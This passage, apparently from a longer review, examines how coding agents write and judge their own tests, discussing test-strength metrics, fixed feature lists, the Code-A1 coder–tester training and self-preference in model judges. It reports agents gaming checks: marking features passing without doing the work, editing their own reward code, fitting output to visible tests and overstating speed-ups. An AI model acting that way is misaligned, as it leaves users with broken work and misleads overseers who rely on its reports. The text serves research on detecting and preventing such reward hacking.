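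Agents may also stop early for reasons that don't involve guessing what a grader will reward. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks too soon as it approached its context limit. Smyth and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they had time left.

### A feature list fixed at the start

One way to stop an agent from choosing easy completion criteria is to set the criteria before the work begins. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes such a design. A *harness* is the software around a model that starts its sessions and supplies its files and tools. A long project can outgrow one context window, so the harness divides it into sessions, and in each new session the agent has to work out from files what was done in earlier ones.

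In the first session, an "initializer" turns the user's request into a list of features. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200 features with detailed test steps. A feature might be "the user can rename a conversation", with steps to change the name, reload the page and confirm that the new name is still there. Every feature starts with the field `passes: false`.

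Each later session follows the same routine:

1. Read the progress file and the project's history of changes.
2. Choose one unfinished feature and build it.
3. Test the feature in a browser, as a user would.
4. Save the work and change the feature's field to `passes: true`.

The agent may change only that field. According to a summary of the rules by JR Academy, a training company, the agent may not remove or edit the test items.

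This prevents several of the problems described above. If 120 of 200 features work, the project is 60% complete, and the agent cannot report 100% by deleting the 80 unfinished features from the list. A later session that finds a lot of working code can also see how much remains, so it is less likely to conclude that the project is finished. Because the initializer writes the test steps before any code exists, it cannot tailor them to pass faulty code.

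However, the restriction is mainly an instruction. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown file. AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk about the design point out that the format does not itself prevent destructive edits. A developer could enforce the rule with software that compares the list before and after each session and rejects any change outside the `passes` field.

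Even then, the only field the agent may edit is the one that records success. Changing it from false to true without doing the work is what earned reward in Denison and colleagues' checklist environment. The harness tells the agent to test first, but the agent still marks its own work as passing. That mark can also become wrong later if work on one feature breaks another and nobody repeats the test. In a follow-up, Anthropic's engineers added a separate agent to evaluate the work.

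The feature list can also be flawed. According to ZenML, the initializer and the later coding agent are the same system with different starting prompts, so both can misunderstand the request in the same way. If the initializer leaves a feature off the list, that feature will not count as unfinished.

A thorough list also doesn't guarantee that the agent builds what the user asked for. In *Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested*, two agents had to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, and the researchers scored the results with 222 tests. The agents delivered an unfinished library when they had no access to the tests. They scored almost perfectly when they had access, but they put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page and left the library unused or missing.

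## How strong agent-written tests are and how that is measured

Passing a test is evidence of good work only if bad work would have failed it. Researchers have several ways to estimate how strong a set of tests is, and these can give conflicting results even for a single line of code.

Suppose a median function sorts the list and averages the numbers at the two middle positions, which are the same when the length is odd. The function has no branches, so a single call runs every line. The table compares four possible tests for it.

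| Test | Lines run | Assertion | Fails if the function does nothing | Fails if the function returns the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `median([1, 3, 2, 5])` | 100% | none | no | no |
| `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) is not None` | 100% | weak | yes | no |
| `assert median([3]) == 3` | 100% | strong | yes | no |
| `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5` | 100% | strong | yes | yes |

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test cannot find a fault in code that it never runs, but high coverage is much less informative. All four tests reach 100%, including the one with no assertion, which fails only if the function crashes. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing with Coding Agents* that such a test raises coverage without checking what the code does. Coverage also doesn't account for missing code.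 If the median function lacks a check for empty lists that it needs, its coverage is still 100%.

*Assertion strength* is how narrowly a check restricts the result. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) counts an assertion as weak if it checks only that a value exists, is true or has a certain type, and as strong if it checks something more specific, such as an exact value or a particular error. Software can classify thousands of assertions this way without running them. But the classification doesn't take the test's input into account, so `assert median([3]) == 3` counts as strong even though a function that returns the mean would pass. An exact assertion can also require the wrong value, or reject a correct answer when a task has several.

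### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether tests catch faults. The tester starts with a correct program, makes many copies with one small change in each, and runs the tests on every copy. Suppose an agent's tests for the median function use only lists of odd length, and the tester makes 20 altered copies. For example, one copy skips the sorting, and another returns the upper of the two middle numbers instead of their average. If the tests fail on 13 copies and pass on the other 7, the *mutation score* is 13/20, or 65%.

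The surviving copies show what the tests lack. The copy that returns the upper of the two middle numbers survives because no test uses a list of even length, and adding `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5` would catch it. Some changes are harmless. A copy that sorts from largest to smallest still returns the right median, so no test should fail on it. If one of the seven survivors is of this kind, excluding it raises the score to 13/19, or 68%. Finding the harmless changes can take human judgement, and running every test on every copy is slow for a large program.

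Two schemes described earlier used the same idea. Inverse mutation testing used it to check planted bugs, and DafnyCert used altered programs to expose weak specifications.

Mutation testing changes existing code, so it is poor at representing requirements that the programmer forgot. It can also mislead if the starting program is wrong. Suppose a median function returns the lower middle number for lists of even length, and the agent copied all its expected values from the function's output. The original passes every test, while most altered copies fail because their outputs differ. The mutation score would be high even though the tests expect the wrong answer for those lists. To detect tests tailored to the code, or errors that the code and tests share, the tester has to start from an independently checked program.

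### Comparing self-written tests with held-out tests

Another approach is to score the same programs with both the agent's tests and held-out tests. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 70 pass its own tests and 50 pass the held-out tests. The gap is 20 percentage points. If 45 programs pass both sets, then 25 are false passes and 5 are false failures, assuming that the held-out tests are right. In general,

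gap = share of false passes − share of false failures.

A small gap can therefore mean that two large errors cancel out. If an agent's tests accepted 20 bad programs and rejected 20 good ones, the gap would be zero. It is safer to report the two shares separately.

The gap also depends on the programs being tested. If every program is correct, ten copies of a trivial test produce no gap, whereas mutation testing would expose the weakness because it runs the tests on deliberately broken programs. During training, the gap can also widen because the tasks have become harder, even if the tests are no weaker. A comparison run, like the one without the loophole in the `run_tests` experiment, helps to show whether weaker tests or harder tasks widened the gap.

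Held-out tests have gaps of their own, as the extended version of HumanEval showed, and open-ended tasks may have none.

### Tests written during ordinary coding work

Most of what researchers know about agent-written tests comes from benchmark runs and changes to public software. In these settings, the tests guide the agent's work or become part of the project, but don't determine a training reward. Weak tests alone therefore don't show that an agent was gaming a score, though they give some idea of the tests a model might write at the start of training if its reward depended on them.

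*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The agents used a simple harness that let them run commands and advised them to test edge cases, but did not require them to or specify how. A repair counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's own tests.

| Model | Wrote a new test file | Issues solved |
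|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Models that wrote test files more often did not generally solve more issues. But the count included only new Python files whose names marked them as tests. An agent could also run the project's existing tests or try out its code in a short command, so GPT-5.2 may have checked its work much more often than 2.4% of the time.

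To see whether writing tests made a difference, the researchers changed the instructions for four models. They asked two to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the model started or stopped as asked | Issues solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
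| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant, but this does not mean the tests are useless. For Kimi, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The totals also don't show changes in which issues the models solved. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each model attempted each issue only once per instruction.

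The effect may be small because many of these files do little testing. Across the five models that wrote enough files to analyse, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions. An assertion such as `assert result == 2.5` fails when the value is wrong, while `print(result)` displays the value and leaves the agent to decide whether it is right. Printing values can help an agent understand unfamiliar code, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may approve a wrong value. The number of test files an agent writes is therefore a poor guide to how strictly it checked its work.

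### Comparisons with tests written by people

Jhanglani and colleagues classified 14.3% of the agents' assertions in public Python projects as weak, compared with 11.9% of those written by people. The difference is small and may not be real, because their software detected the named methods of one Python testing library but not the plain `assert` statements common in another. It found assertions in only about 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files. The researchers acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison.

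The same study found more standard boundary values in agents' tests than in people's. Zero appeared as an input at a rate of 27.7% for agents and 11.2% for people, and an empty list or dictionary at 15.0% for agents and 8.1% for people. These counts leave out values stored in variables, so they may underestimate both groups. They still suggest that agents do not simply avoid awkward inputs when nothing rewards them for doing so.

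Agents may also rely too much on *mocks*, stand-ins for parts of a system that a test would otherwise use. Suppose a function fetches prices from a web service and returns their median. A test might replace the service with a mock that always returns [1, 3, 2, 5]. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but if the real service starts sending prices as text, the function breaks and the test still passes.

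Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million *commits*, or saved sets of changes, from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. Part of this difference reflects which projects use agents. Within the same project, the typical rates were 27% for agent commits and 24% for the others in projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, which the researchers rate as a negligible effect. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the rates were 36% and 28%, which they rate as a small effect.

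Comparisons that combine many projects can also hide a difference. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 *pull requests* (proposed code changes) from 391 Java projects. Of the accepted pull requests with agent involvement, 60.1% changed test code, compared with 59.4% of those without it. But agents worked more in projects where people change tests less often. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent was involved.

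Their results do not suggest that agents' tests are generally weaker than people's. Of the tests added with agents, 6.4% lacked an explicit check, compared with 10.6% of those added by people, and the difference remained when the researchers compared tests of similar length within the same project. Some of the difference may be stylistic, because people's tests called helper methods somewhat more often and the analysis did not count checks inside those methods. Tests with at least one assertion averaged 2.39 assertions with agents and 2.36 without. The researchers detected no difference in the use of mocks, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

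These findings are consistent with the figures on weak assertions, since agents could include checks more often and still write slightly weaker ones. The Java study also covers only accepted pull requests, which people may have reviewed and corrected, so it describes the tests that projects kept rather than everything the agents wrote.

Coverage results are mixed. In pull requests that changed both program code and tests, the tests ran 51.3% of the new program lines when agents were involved and 48.1% when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5% of the code they exercised, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. That result needs confirmation because only 11 projects had test-only changes from both groups.

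In the Java projects, agents added new tests more often than people did but changed or deleted existing ones less often. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues that suggests a reason. Three coding agents could repair failing tests, but they did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the program's updated behaviour. An outdated test that passes doesn't show the agent where to look, as a failure would, so a set of tests can grow weaker as the program changes, even if nobody edits it.

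The most direct way to weaken an existing test is to remove all its checks. Agents did this in 0.79% of the tests they modified, and people did it in 0.49%. The removals were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless because the checks were moved into a helper method. The study therefore does not establish whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

### When writing tests is the task

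These field comparisons cover the form of the tests and the code they run, but not whether the tests catch faults. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Scale AI that includes a simple check of this. In each of its 90 test-writing tasks, an agent receives a description of some behaviour in a real project and must write tests for it. The software runs the tests on the working code, then replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing and runs them again. The tests must pass the first time and fail the second.

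That is a very easy form of mutation testing. In the median example, `assert median([3]) == 3` would be enough, since an empty function returns nothing and fails the assertion. The benchmark therefore also uses a judge to compare the tests with an expert-written rubric of the cases they must cover. The agent must also submit an accurate list of the tests it added.

GPT-5.4 had the best result on all these requirements together, at 44.4%. Models passed the stub check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the required parts of the rubric. When a model passed only the stub check, its tests would usually fail if the feature were missing but not if it went wrong in a particular way. Raghavendra and colleagues report that even the top models missed edge cases. The agents had nothing to gain from leaving cases out here, so the omissions look like limits of skill or effort.

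### Claims that the tests do not check

A strong test can still check something other than the agent's main claim. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make public software faster. The agents changed tests in 37% of them, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Projects were no more likely to accept changes with tests than changes without them.

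When an agent writes a performance test, it also chooses the time limit. In one accepted change to the scheduling software Cal.com, the agent Devin reported that it had cut a function's running time from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds, but its new test allowed 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested lowering the limit to 1 second, but code more than ten times slower than Devin reported would still pass.

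Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 accepted changes that had altered a test. By their criterion, 18 delivered the claimed speed-up, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. Ordinary correctness tests would not reveal a missing speed-up, because slow code can return the right answer. A speed test with a few inputs could easily miss the changed behaviour.

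### Faults that the agent did not foresee

Tests written by an agent are least likely to catch a problem that the agent never considered. In one case, a contributor changed how Pytest, a Python testing tool, recognises virtual environments (separate folders of installed packages) by having it look for a standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review, but 23 days later users discovered that environments made with the package manager conda did not contain the file.

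*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight-SWE, a benchmark built from 212 cases. Each case pairs a change to a public project with a later repair of a defect that the change introduced. The agent receives only the original task, and held-out tests check whether it completed that task and avoided the later defect.

Across eleven models, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases on average, but completed it without introducing the defect in only 14.8%. The defects were often easy to repair. In one case, a library ran a user's function that could return a Python generator, whose values can be read only once. The requested change made the library read the values twice, so the second read found nothing. A one-line change later fixed the problem, but all eleven models had missed it. A test that used an ordinary list would not have revealed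 it either, because a list can be read repeatedly.

Five of the models repaired an average of 91.2% of the defects when the researchers described the defects to them. The same models had completed the original task and avoided the defect only 19.9% of the time. The comparison is not exact, because for the repairs the models started from a later version of the code and had only one known defect to fix. Still, the large difference suggests that the main difficulty was recognising the problem. Agents also did worse on defects that silently produced a wrong result (12.5%) than on those that caused an error (18.5%).

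The benchmark includes only defects that the original developers introduced and their reviewers missed. The original changes would therefore all score zero, so these figures do not show that agents foresee problems less well than people. The benchmark also does not measure the tests that the agents wrote. But an agent that does not think of conda while writing the code is unlikely to think of it while writing the tests, so more tests from the same agent may add little. A short description from somebody who knows about the problem can make a large difference.

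Patel and colleagues also tried to improve the agent's foresight without naming the defect. They either asked the agent at the start to consider edge cases that the task did not mention, or had it review its finished work and repair any problems it found. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed without the later defect.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to consider unstated cases | Review of finished work |
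|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84, 18 | 83, 32 | 70, 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78, 25 | 75, 33 | 68, 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60, 17 | 45, 14 | 57, 18 |

The prompt to consider unstated cases improved foresight for the two stronger models with little loss on the original task, but it made Sonnet 5 worse at both. Reviewing the finished work improved foresight for all three models but reduced the number of tasks they completed. Trying to prevent more faults can also introduce new ones. When asked to consider unstated cases in a task from the networking library aiohttp, Opus 5 anticipated the later repair but also made clean-up changes that caused the original task's tests to fail.

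## Separating the author of the criteria from the agent being scored

A different author may think of cases that the agent overlooked, such as the conda environments in the Pytest change, and has less reason to be lenient. The table lists several ways to separate the author of the criteria from the agent, and shows how far each one prevents weak criteria, criteria tailored to the work, and errors shared by the criteria and the work.

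| Form of separation | Weak | Tailored | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests written by people | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| A different model as tester | Only if rewarded for strictness | Only if it gains nothing from a pass | Partly |
| The same model, without sight of the code | No | Yes | No |
| A frozen copy of the model | Stops further weakening | Only without sight of the code | No |
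| Criteria fixed before work begins | No | Yes | No |
| No credit to the test-writing step | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | No |

The DeepMind experiment showed that hiding the code or finalizing the tests in advance does not prevent weak tests. Withholding credit from the test-writing step helped in that experiment.

A frozen copy cannot learn to write easier tests, but it keeps the weaknesses it started with. Freezing helps only if the frozen model writes the criteria. In the loan experiment, the policy still wrote the summaries, and it learned to influence the frozen model that read them.

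Tests written by people offer some protection against all three failures, but they can have gaps or fit the task badly. *The Verification Horizon* required tests taken from public software projects to fail on the code before a repair and pass after it. This rules out tests that accept or reject everything, but it doesn't ensure that the tests match the written task, because some of what the developers wanted may appear only in discussions that the agent never sees.

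### Why two copies repeat each other's mistakes

Two copies of one model tend to misread the same tasks, even if neither sees the other's output. Suppose one task in ten contains a phrase that the model misreads 90% of the time, and that it misreads the other tasks 1% of the time. Each copy then misreads 9.9% of tasks. Both misread 8.1% of tasks, because they tend to misread the same phrases, compared with about 1% if their mistakes were independent. When the copy that writes the code misreads a task, the copy that writes the tests reads it correctly less than a fifth of the time.

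A model from another developer helps to the extent that it misinterprets different phrases. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) note in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that most models are probably related to some degree, because they learn from similar data or from one another's outputs.

The source of a test's expected answers can matter more than which model writes the test. Liang and colleagues point out that a checker that consults an independent source adds new evidence even if it is the same model as the agent being scored. For example, a copy of the agent that wrongly believes the median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 2 can still write a correct test if it gets the expected value by running a trusted program.

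### Code-A1: a coder and a tester with opposed rewards

Code-A1 combines a separate tester with a trusted source of answers. Wang and colleagues started with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open coding model, and trained one to write programs (the coder) and the other to write tests (the tester). They repeated the experiment with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 9,688 hard problems, each with a reference solution, and training lasted 111 steps. For each problem:

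1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the task and one of the programs, and writes eight sets of five tests for it. It does the same for each of the other programs.
3. Software runs each test's input through the reference solution. It discards tests that crash or repeat another test in the set, and replaces any wrong expected value with the reference solution's answer.
4. The software runs each program on the tests written for it, and on stored tests that earlier programs failed.
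5. The coder earns more when its programs pass, and the tester earns more when they fail.

The tester's prompt describes every program as "Buggy Code" and asks for inputs that would expose the bug. Repeated tests count as invalid, so the tester would earn little by submitting ten copies of one test, as the DeepMind agent learned to do.

The Mistake Book stores past failures and keeps a count for each test. Each failure adds one to the test's count and each pass subtracts one, and the software removes the test when its count reaches zero. Once a problem has stored tests, the coder's reward is the average of its pass rates on the stored and new tests. A program that passes 80% of the new tests but 40% of the stored ones earns 0.6, so the coder cannot earn full reward just by passing easy new tests.

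In one problem, the coder had to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without repeating a set. Its program did not skip repeated numbers properly, but it passed the tests supplied with the problem and those the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester tried lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], for which the program returned the same set more than once.

### A tester that is too strict

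If a tester earned reward only for making programs fail, it could write `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 7`, which every correct program fails. A correct program would then earn no more than a wrong one, and the coder would learn nothing from the comparison.

Code-A1 therefore gives equal weight to validity and difficulty. If v is the share of the five tests that are valid and d is their difficulty, the tester's reward is

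R = 0.5v + 0.5d.

When the Mistake Book has no tests for the problem, d is the share of the new tests that the program fails. An expected value that the software had to correct still counts as invalid in v.

Suppose the program under test finds the median correctly for odd-length lists but not for even-length lists. The table compares Code-A1's reward with rewards based only on difficulty or only on validity.

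| The tester's five tests | Difficulty only | Equal mix | Validity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five odd lists, right answers | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two odd lists and three even ones, right answers | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| The same five lists, all with wrong answers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Only the equal mix of difficulty and validity gives the highest reward to tests that are both correct and demanding. A tester rewarded for difficulty alone has no reason to work out the right answers, because the software corrects them before running the program, and one rewarded for validity alone has no reason to include lists of even length.

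The experiments with the smallest model followed this pattern. Wang and colleagues measured test quality by multiplying the percentage of correct tests by the mutation score. The result was 7.14 when the reward weighted validity and difficulty equally, but 3.94 when it used difficulty alone. When it used validity alone, the tester ended up writing trivial tests.

In another version, the tester supplied only inputs and the reference solution supplied all the answers. Test quality fell to 2.43, but the coder's average score barely changed, from 56.95% to 56.59%. The reference solution already protected the coder from wrong expected values, so making the tester predict answers helped mainly by teaching it to write complete tests.

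The balance between validity and difficulty also changes during training. When stored tests exist, the difficulty term becomes

d = (h − p + 1)/2,

where h is the program's pass rate on the stored tests and p is its pass rate on the new ones. All eight sets of tests for a program have the same h, so it drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. What remains is half the earlier effect of difficulty. Making the program fail one more test out of five used to add 0.1 to the tester's reward, and now adds 0.05, while an invalid test still costs 0.1.

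A test can also be too strict even when its expected value matches the reference solution. If the reference solution returned `None` for an empty list, the median test that requires `None` would count as valid, and the tester would earn reward when a sensible program raised an error. Similarly, the tests in the example with three numbers require the sets in a particular order, although the problem does not state one. Liang and colleagues warn that checking tests against a reference solution assumes that the tests ignore such incidental behaviour. A tester rewarded when programs fail has an incentive to look for that behaviour.

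### How much the separate tester contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Code-A1 with two other ways of training the same models. One used the tests supplied with the problems. The other, which they call self-play, had a single model write both programs and tests, but hid the programs from it while it wrote the tests. The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks.

| Model size | Before training | Supplied tests | One model in both roles | Code-A1 |
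|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 had the highest average at every size, but its lead over the supplied tests was only 0.35 to 1.01 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. Wang and colleagues describe the supplied tests as human-annotated. However, the problems come from KodCode, which its creators call a synthetic dataset, so people may not have written those tests.

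The paper also highlights that the 3-billion-parameter tester scored 15.29 for test quality, compared with 14.72 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. But a single 3-billion-parameter model trained in both roles scored 15.09, so most of that lead did not require a separate tester. At all three sizes, Code-A1's tests were more often correct, but the single model's tests had a higher mutation score, meaning they caught more planted faults. Rewarding a separate tester for making programs fail therefore did not make its tests better at catching these faults.

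The main argument for using two models is that a single model that can see its code may write easy tests for it, which is called self-collusion. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because their single-model baseline never saw the code. They support the claim by citing Denison and colleagues, whose model edited checklists and its own reward code but did not write easy tests for its own programs.

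Whether collusion would occur probably depends on how training assigns credit. If one reward covers both the tests and the program, easy tests can increase it. If training reinforces the tests only with the tester's reward, easy tests lower that reward with no offsetting gain, even when one model plays both roles. A version of the baseline that could see the code would help settle the question.

Letting the tester see the code seems to help. When Wang and colleagues hid the programs from Code-A1's tester, the smallest coder's average fell from 56.95% to 55.00%. The single model, which also wrote tests without seeing the code, averaged 55.88%. The two systems differ in other ways, including how they match tests to programs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it provides no evidence that using two models helps by itself.

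Both systems also checked their tests against the reference solution, so the experiment cannot show whether a separate tester would be enough without trusted answers. The reference solution corrects errors that both models make about what a program should return, and it prevents either model from presenting a faulty program's output as the right answer.

### Separate evaluators in working systems

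Developers also separate these roles in systems that don't train a model. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a successor to its earlier harness, which used a fixed feature list. In the new system, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it by clicking through the running program as a user would. The evaluator grades the work on several criteria, and the generator must try again if any grade falls below a fixed threshold.

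The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in visual design. Using a separate evaluator did not solve this immediately. Early versions found real faults but then rationalized approving the work, and they tested superficially and missed edge cases. The engineer repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements they disagreed with, and changed its instructions. The post says it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

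The generator still helps to write the criteria. Before each stage of work, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree. For one stage, they agreed on 27 criteria for a game-level editor. As with the fixed feature list, the generator cannot fit the criteria to finished code, but both agents can still misread the request in the same way.

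In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. Games made with the single agent's program did not respond to the player's input, while those made with the harness's program were playable, although the harness cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used only one request, and the harness also had a planner and far more computing time, so the result does not show how much the evaluator contributed. A later music program provides more direct evidence, because the evaluator found that its audio recording button did not record anything.

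ReqEvolve separates the roles less completely. Fahim and Ferrari (2026), in *ReqEvolve*, describe a system that adds functions to software while it is running, in response to requests such as "I want to discover people to connect with". It fills in missing details, turns the request into acceptance criteria, writes tests from them, and then writes code to pass the tests. GPT-4.1 performs all the steps that need a language model. The researchers acknowledge that this creates a risk of collusion between the tests and the code, and list four measures against it:

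- different instructions for each role;
- a new call to the model for each role, so that the roles do not share a conversation;
- an "adjudicator" that reviews the test results and asks for corrections;
- evaluation on new problems that were not in the model's training data.

Using a new call for each role limits what one role learns from another, but the code writer still receives the tests and could fit its program to them. Every role also inherits the same interpretation of the request. If the system misreads "people to connect with" as people nearby, both the tests and the code will reflect that mistake, and the adjudicator may miss it because it is the same model. Testing on new problems makes the evaluation more reliable but does nothing to prevent collusion.

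ReqEvolve can also discard its tests and write new ones when the code repeatedly fails in the same way. This helps if the old tests were wrong, but it could also replace a correct test that the code cannot pass. Liang and colleagues describe a related "self-repair trap", in which repeatedly repairing a test can favour assertions that are easier to pass.

ReqEvolve met all the researchers' criteria in 89.2% of 288 runs, compared with 56.6% for a version without the steps that interpret the request. The researchers wrote those criteria before the experiment, and a different model, o4-mini, applied them, so the final evaluation was more independent than the tests inside the system. In a sample of 267 results, o4-mini agreed with a human reviewer 82.8% of the time. Fahim and Ferrari did not test the four measures separately, so the high score does not show that those measures reduce collusion.

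### Whether models favour their own work

Models may favour their own work when judging it, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. If they do, a separate evaluator based on the same model will be too lenient. The bias is hard to measure. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a model may give its own answers higher marks simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted judgements of the same answers.

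Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference using criteria with objectively correct verdicts. They asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems. For the tests that the programs had actually failed, they calculated how often each judge wrongly reported a pass, then divided the rate for its own programs by the rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

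Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5, even though GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

A high ratio can arise without favouritism. Suppose a strong model acts as judge and misses 40% of failures on hard problems and 2% on easy ones, regardless of which model wrote the program. If it fails only on hard problems itself, it wrongly passes 40% of its own failures. If only a tenth of other models' failures are on hard problems, it wrongly passes 5.8% of theirs, so the ratio is 6.9. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratios above do not include that adjustment.

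In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies in which judges chose between two answers. Where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, they replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. These choices accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. After adjusting for this, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

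Some judges still favoured their own answers. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly less likely to choose its own wrong answers than another model's. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges overrated their own answers by as much as 90%, while others underrated theirs by as much as 38%.

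Hiding the author's name does not reliably remove the bias. According to *UDA*, large models favoured their own answers when these were anonymous and did so less when the real names appeared, while smaller models did the opposite. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that labels can bias a judge in either direction.

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, and a copy of the policy is weak on the same problems as the policy. For a designer, this may matter more than self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A trusted answer can also correct a mistake that most of the judges make, which a vote cannot do.

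### What separation costs

The most reliable forms of separation need trusted answers, which are scarcest for new and open-ended work. Code-A1 requires a reference solution for every training problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that future versions could instead use agreement among several programs, but this would again let through errors that the programs share.

A separate tester also takes more computing time. For each problem, Code-A1 generates 8 programs and 64 sets of tests. The single model generates 8 of each, and training on supplied tests requires only the 8 programs. Training the tester once and reusing its tests can save time. When Wang and colleagues did this with the smallest model, a new coder reached 56.75%, 0.2 points below the version whose tester kept adapting.

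Fixed tests may lose their value in longer training. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves. The small difference in Code-A1 does not contradict this, because 111 steps may be too few for a model to exploit gaps in fixed tests.

Whether a separate evaluator is worth its cost depends on the task. When Anthropic's engineer switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to the more capable Opus 4.6, some tasks no longer needed an evaluator, but it still helped with work at the edge of what the generator could do alone. Building the music program took about four hours and cost $124, even after the engineer simplified the harness.

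Separation can also lose useful information. The agent that did the work may know where it was unsure or took a shortcut, while a tester that sees only the task has to guess. On HumanEval+, the smallest Code-A1 coder scored 72.69% when its tester could read the programs and 68.66% when it could not. Criteria fixed in advance also leave out anything the agent discovers during the work. Anthropic's engineer kept the planner's specification general for a related reason, fearing that a mistaken technical detail would cause errors in everything built from it.

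A designer can recover some of this knowledge by letting the agent add tests to a set that somebody else wrote, without letting it change or remove any. Whether the agent can raise its reward by adding easy tests depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a program passes five of ten independent tests, and the agent adds ten easy ones that the program also passes. If the reward is the share of tests passed, it rises from 50% to 75%. If the reward requires every test to pass, adding tests cannot raise it, but can still expose a fault that the other author missed.

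## Self-assessment and self-written targets in education

Schools and universities also ask students to judge their own work, and education researchers have studied how accurately students do this and what changes when the result counts. In *formative* self-assessment, a student checks work in progress, such as a draft essay, to improve it. In *summative* self-assessment, the student marks finished work, and the mark may count towards a grade. When it does, the student may get a better grade by overlooking a fault, whereas overlooking one in a draft means losing a chance to correct it.

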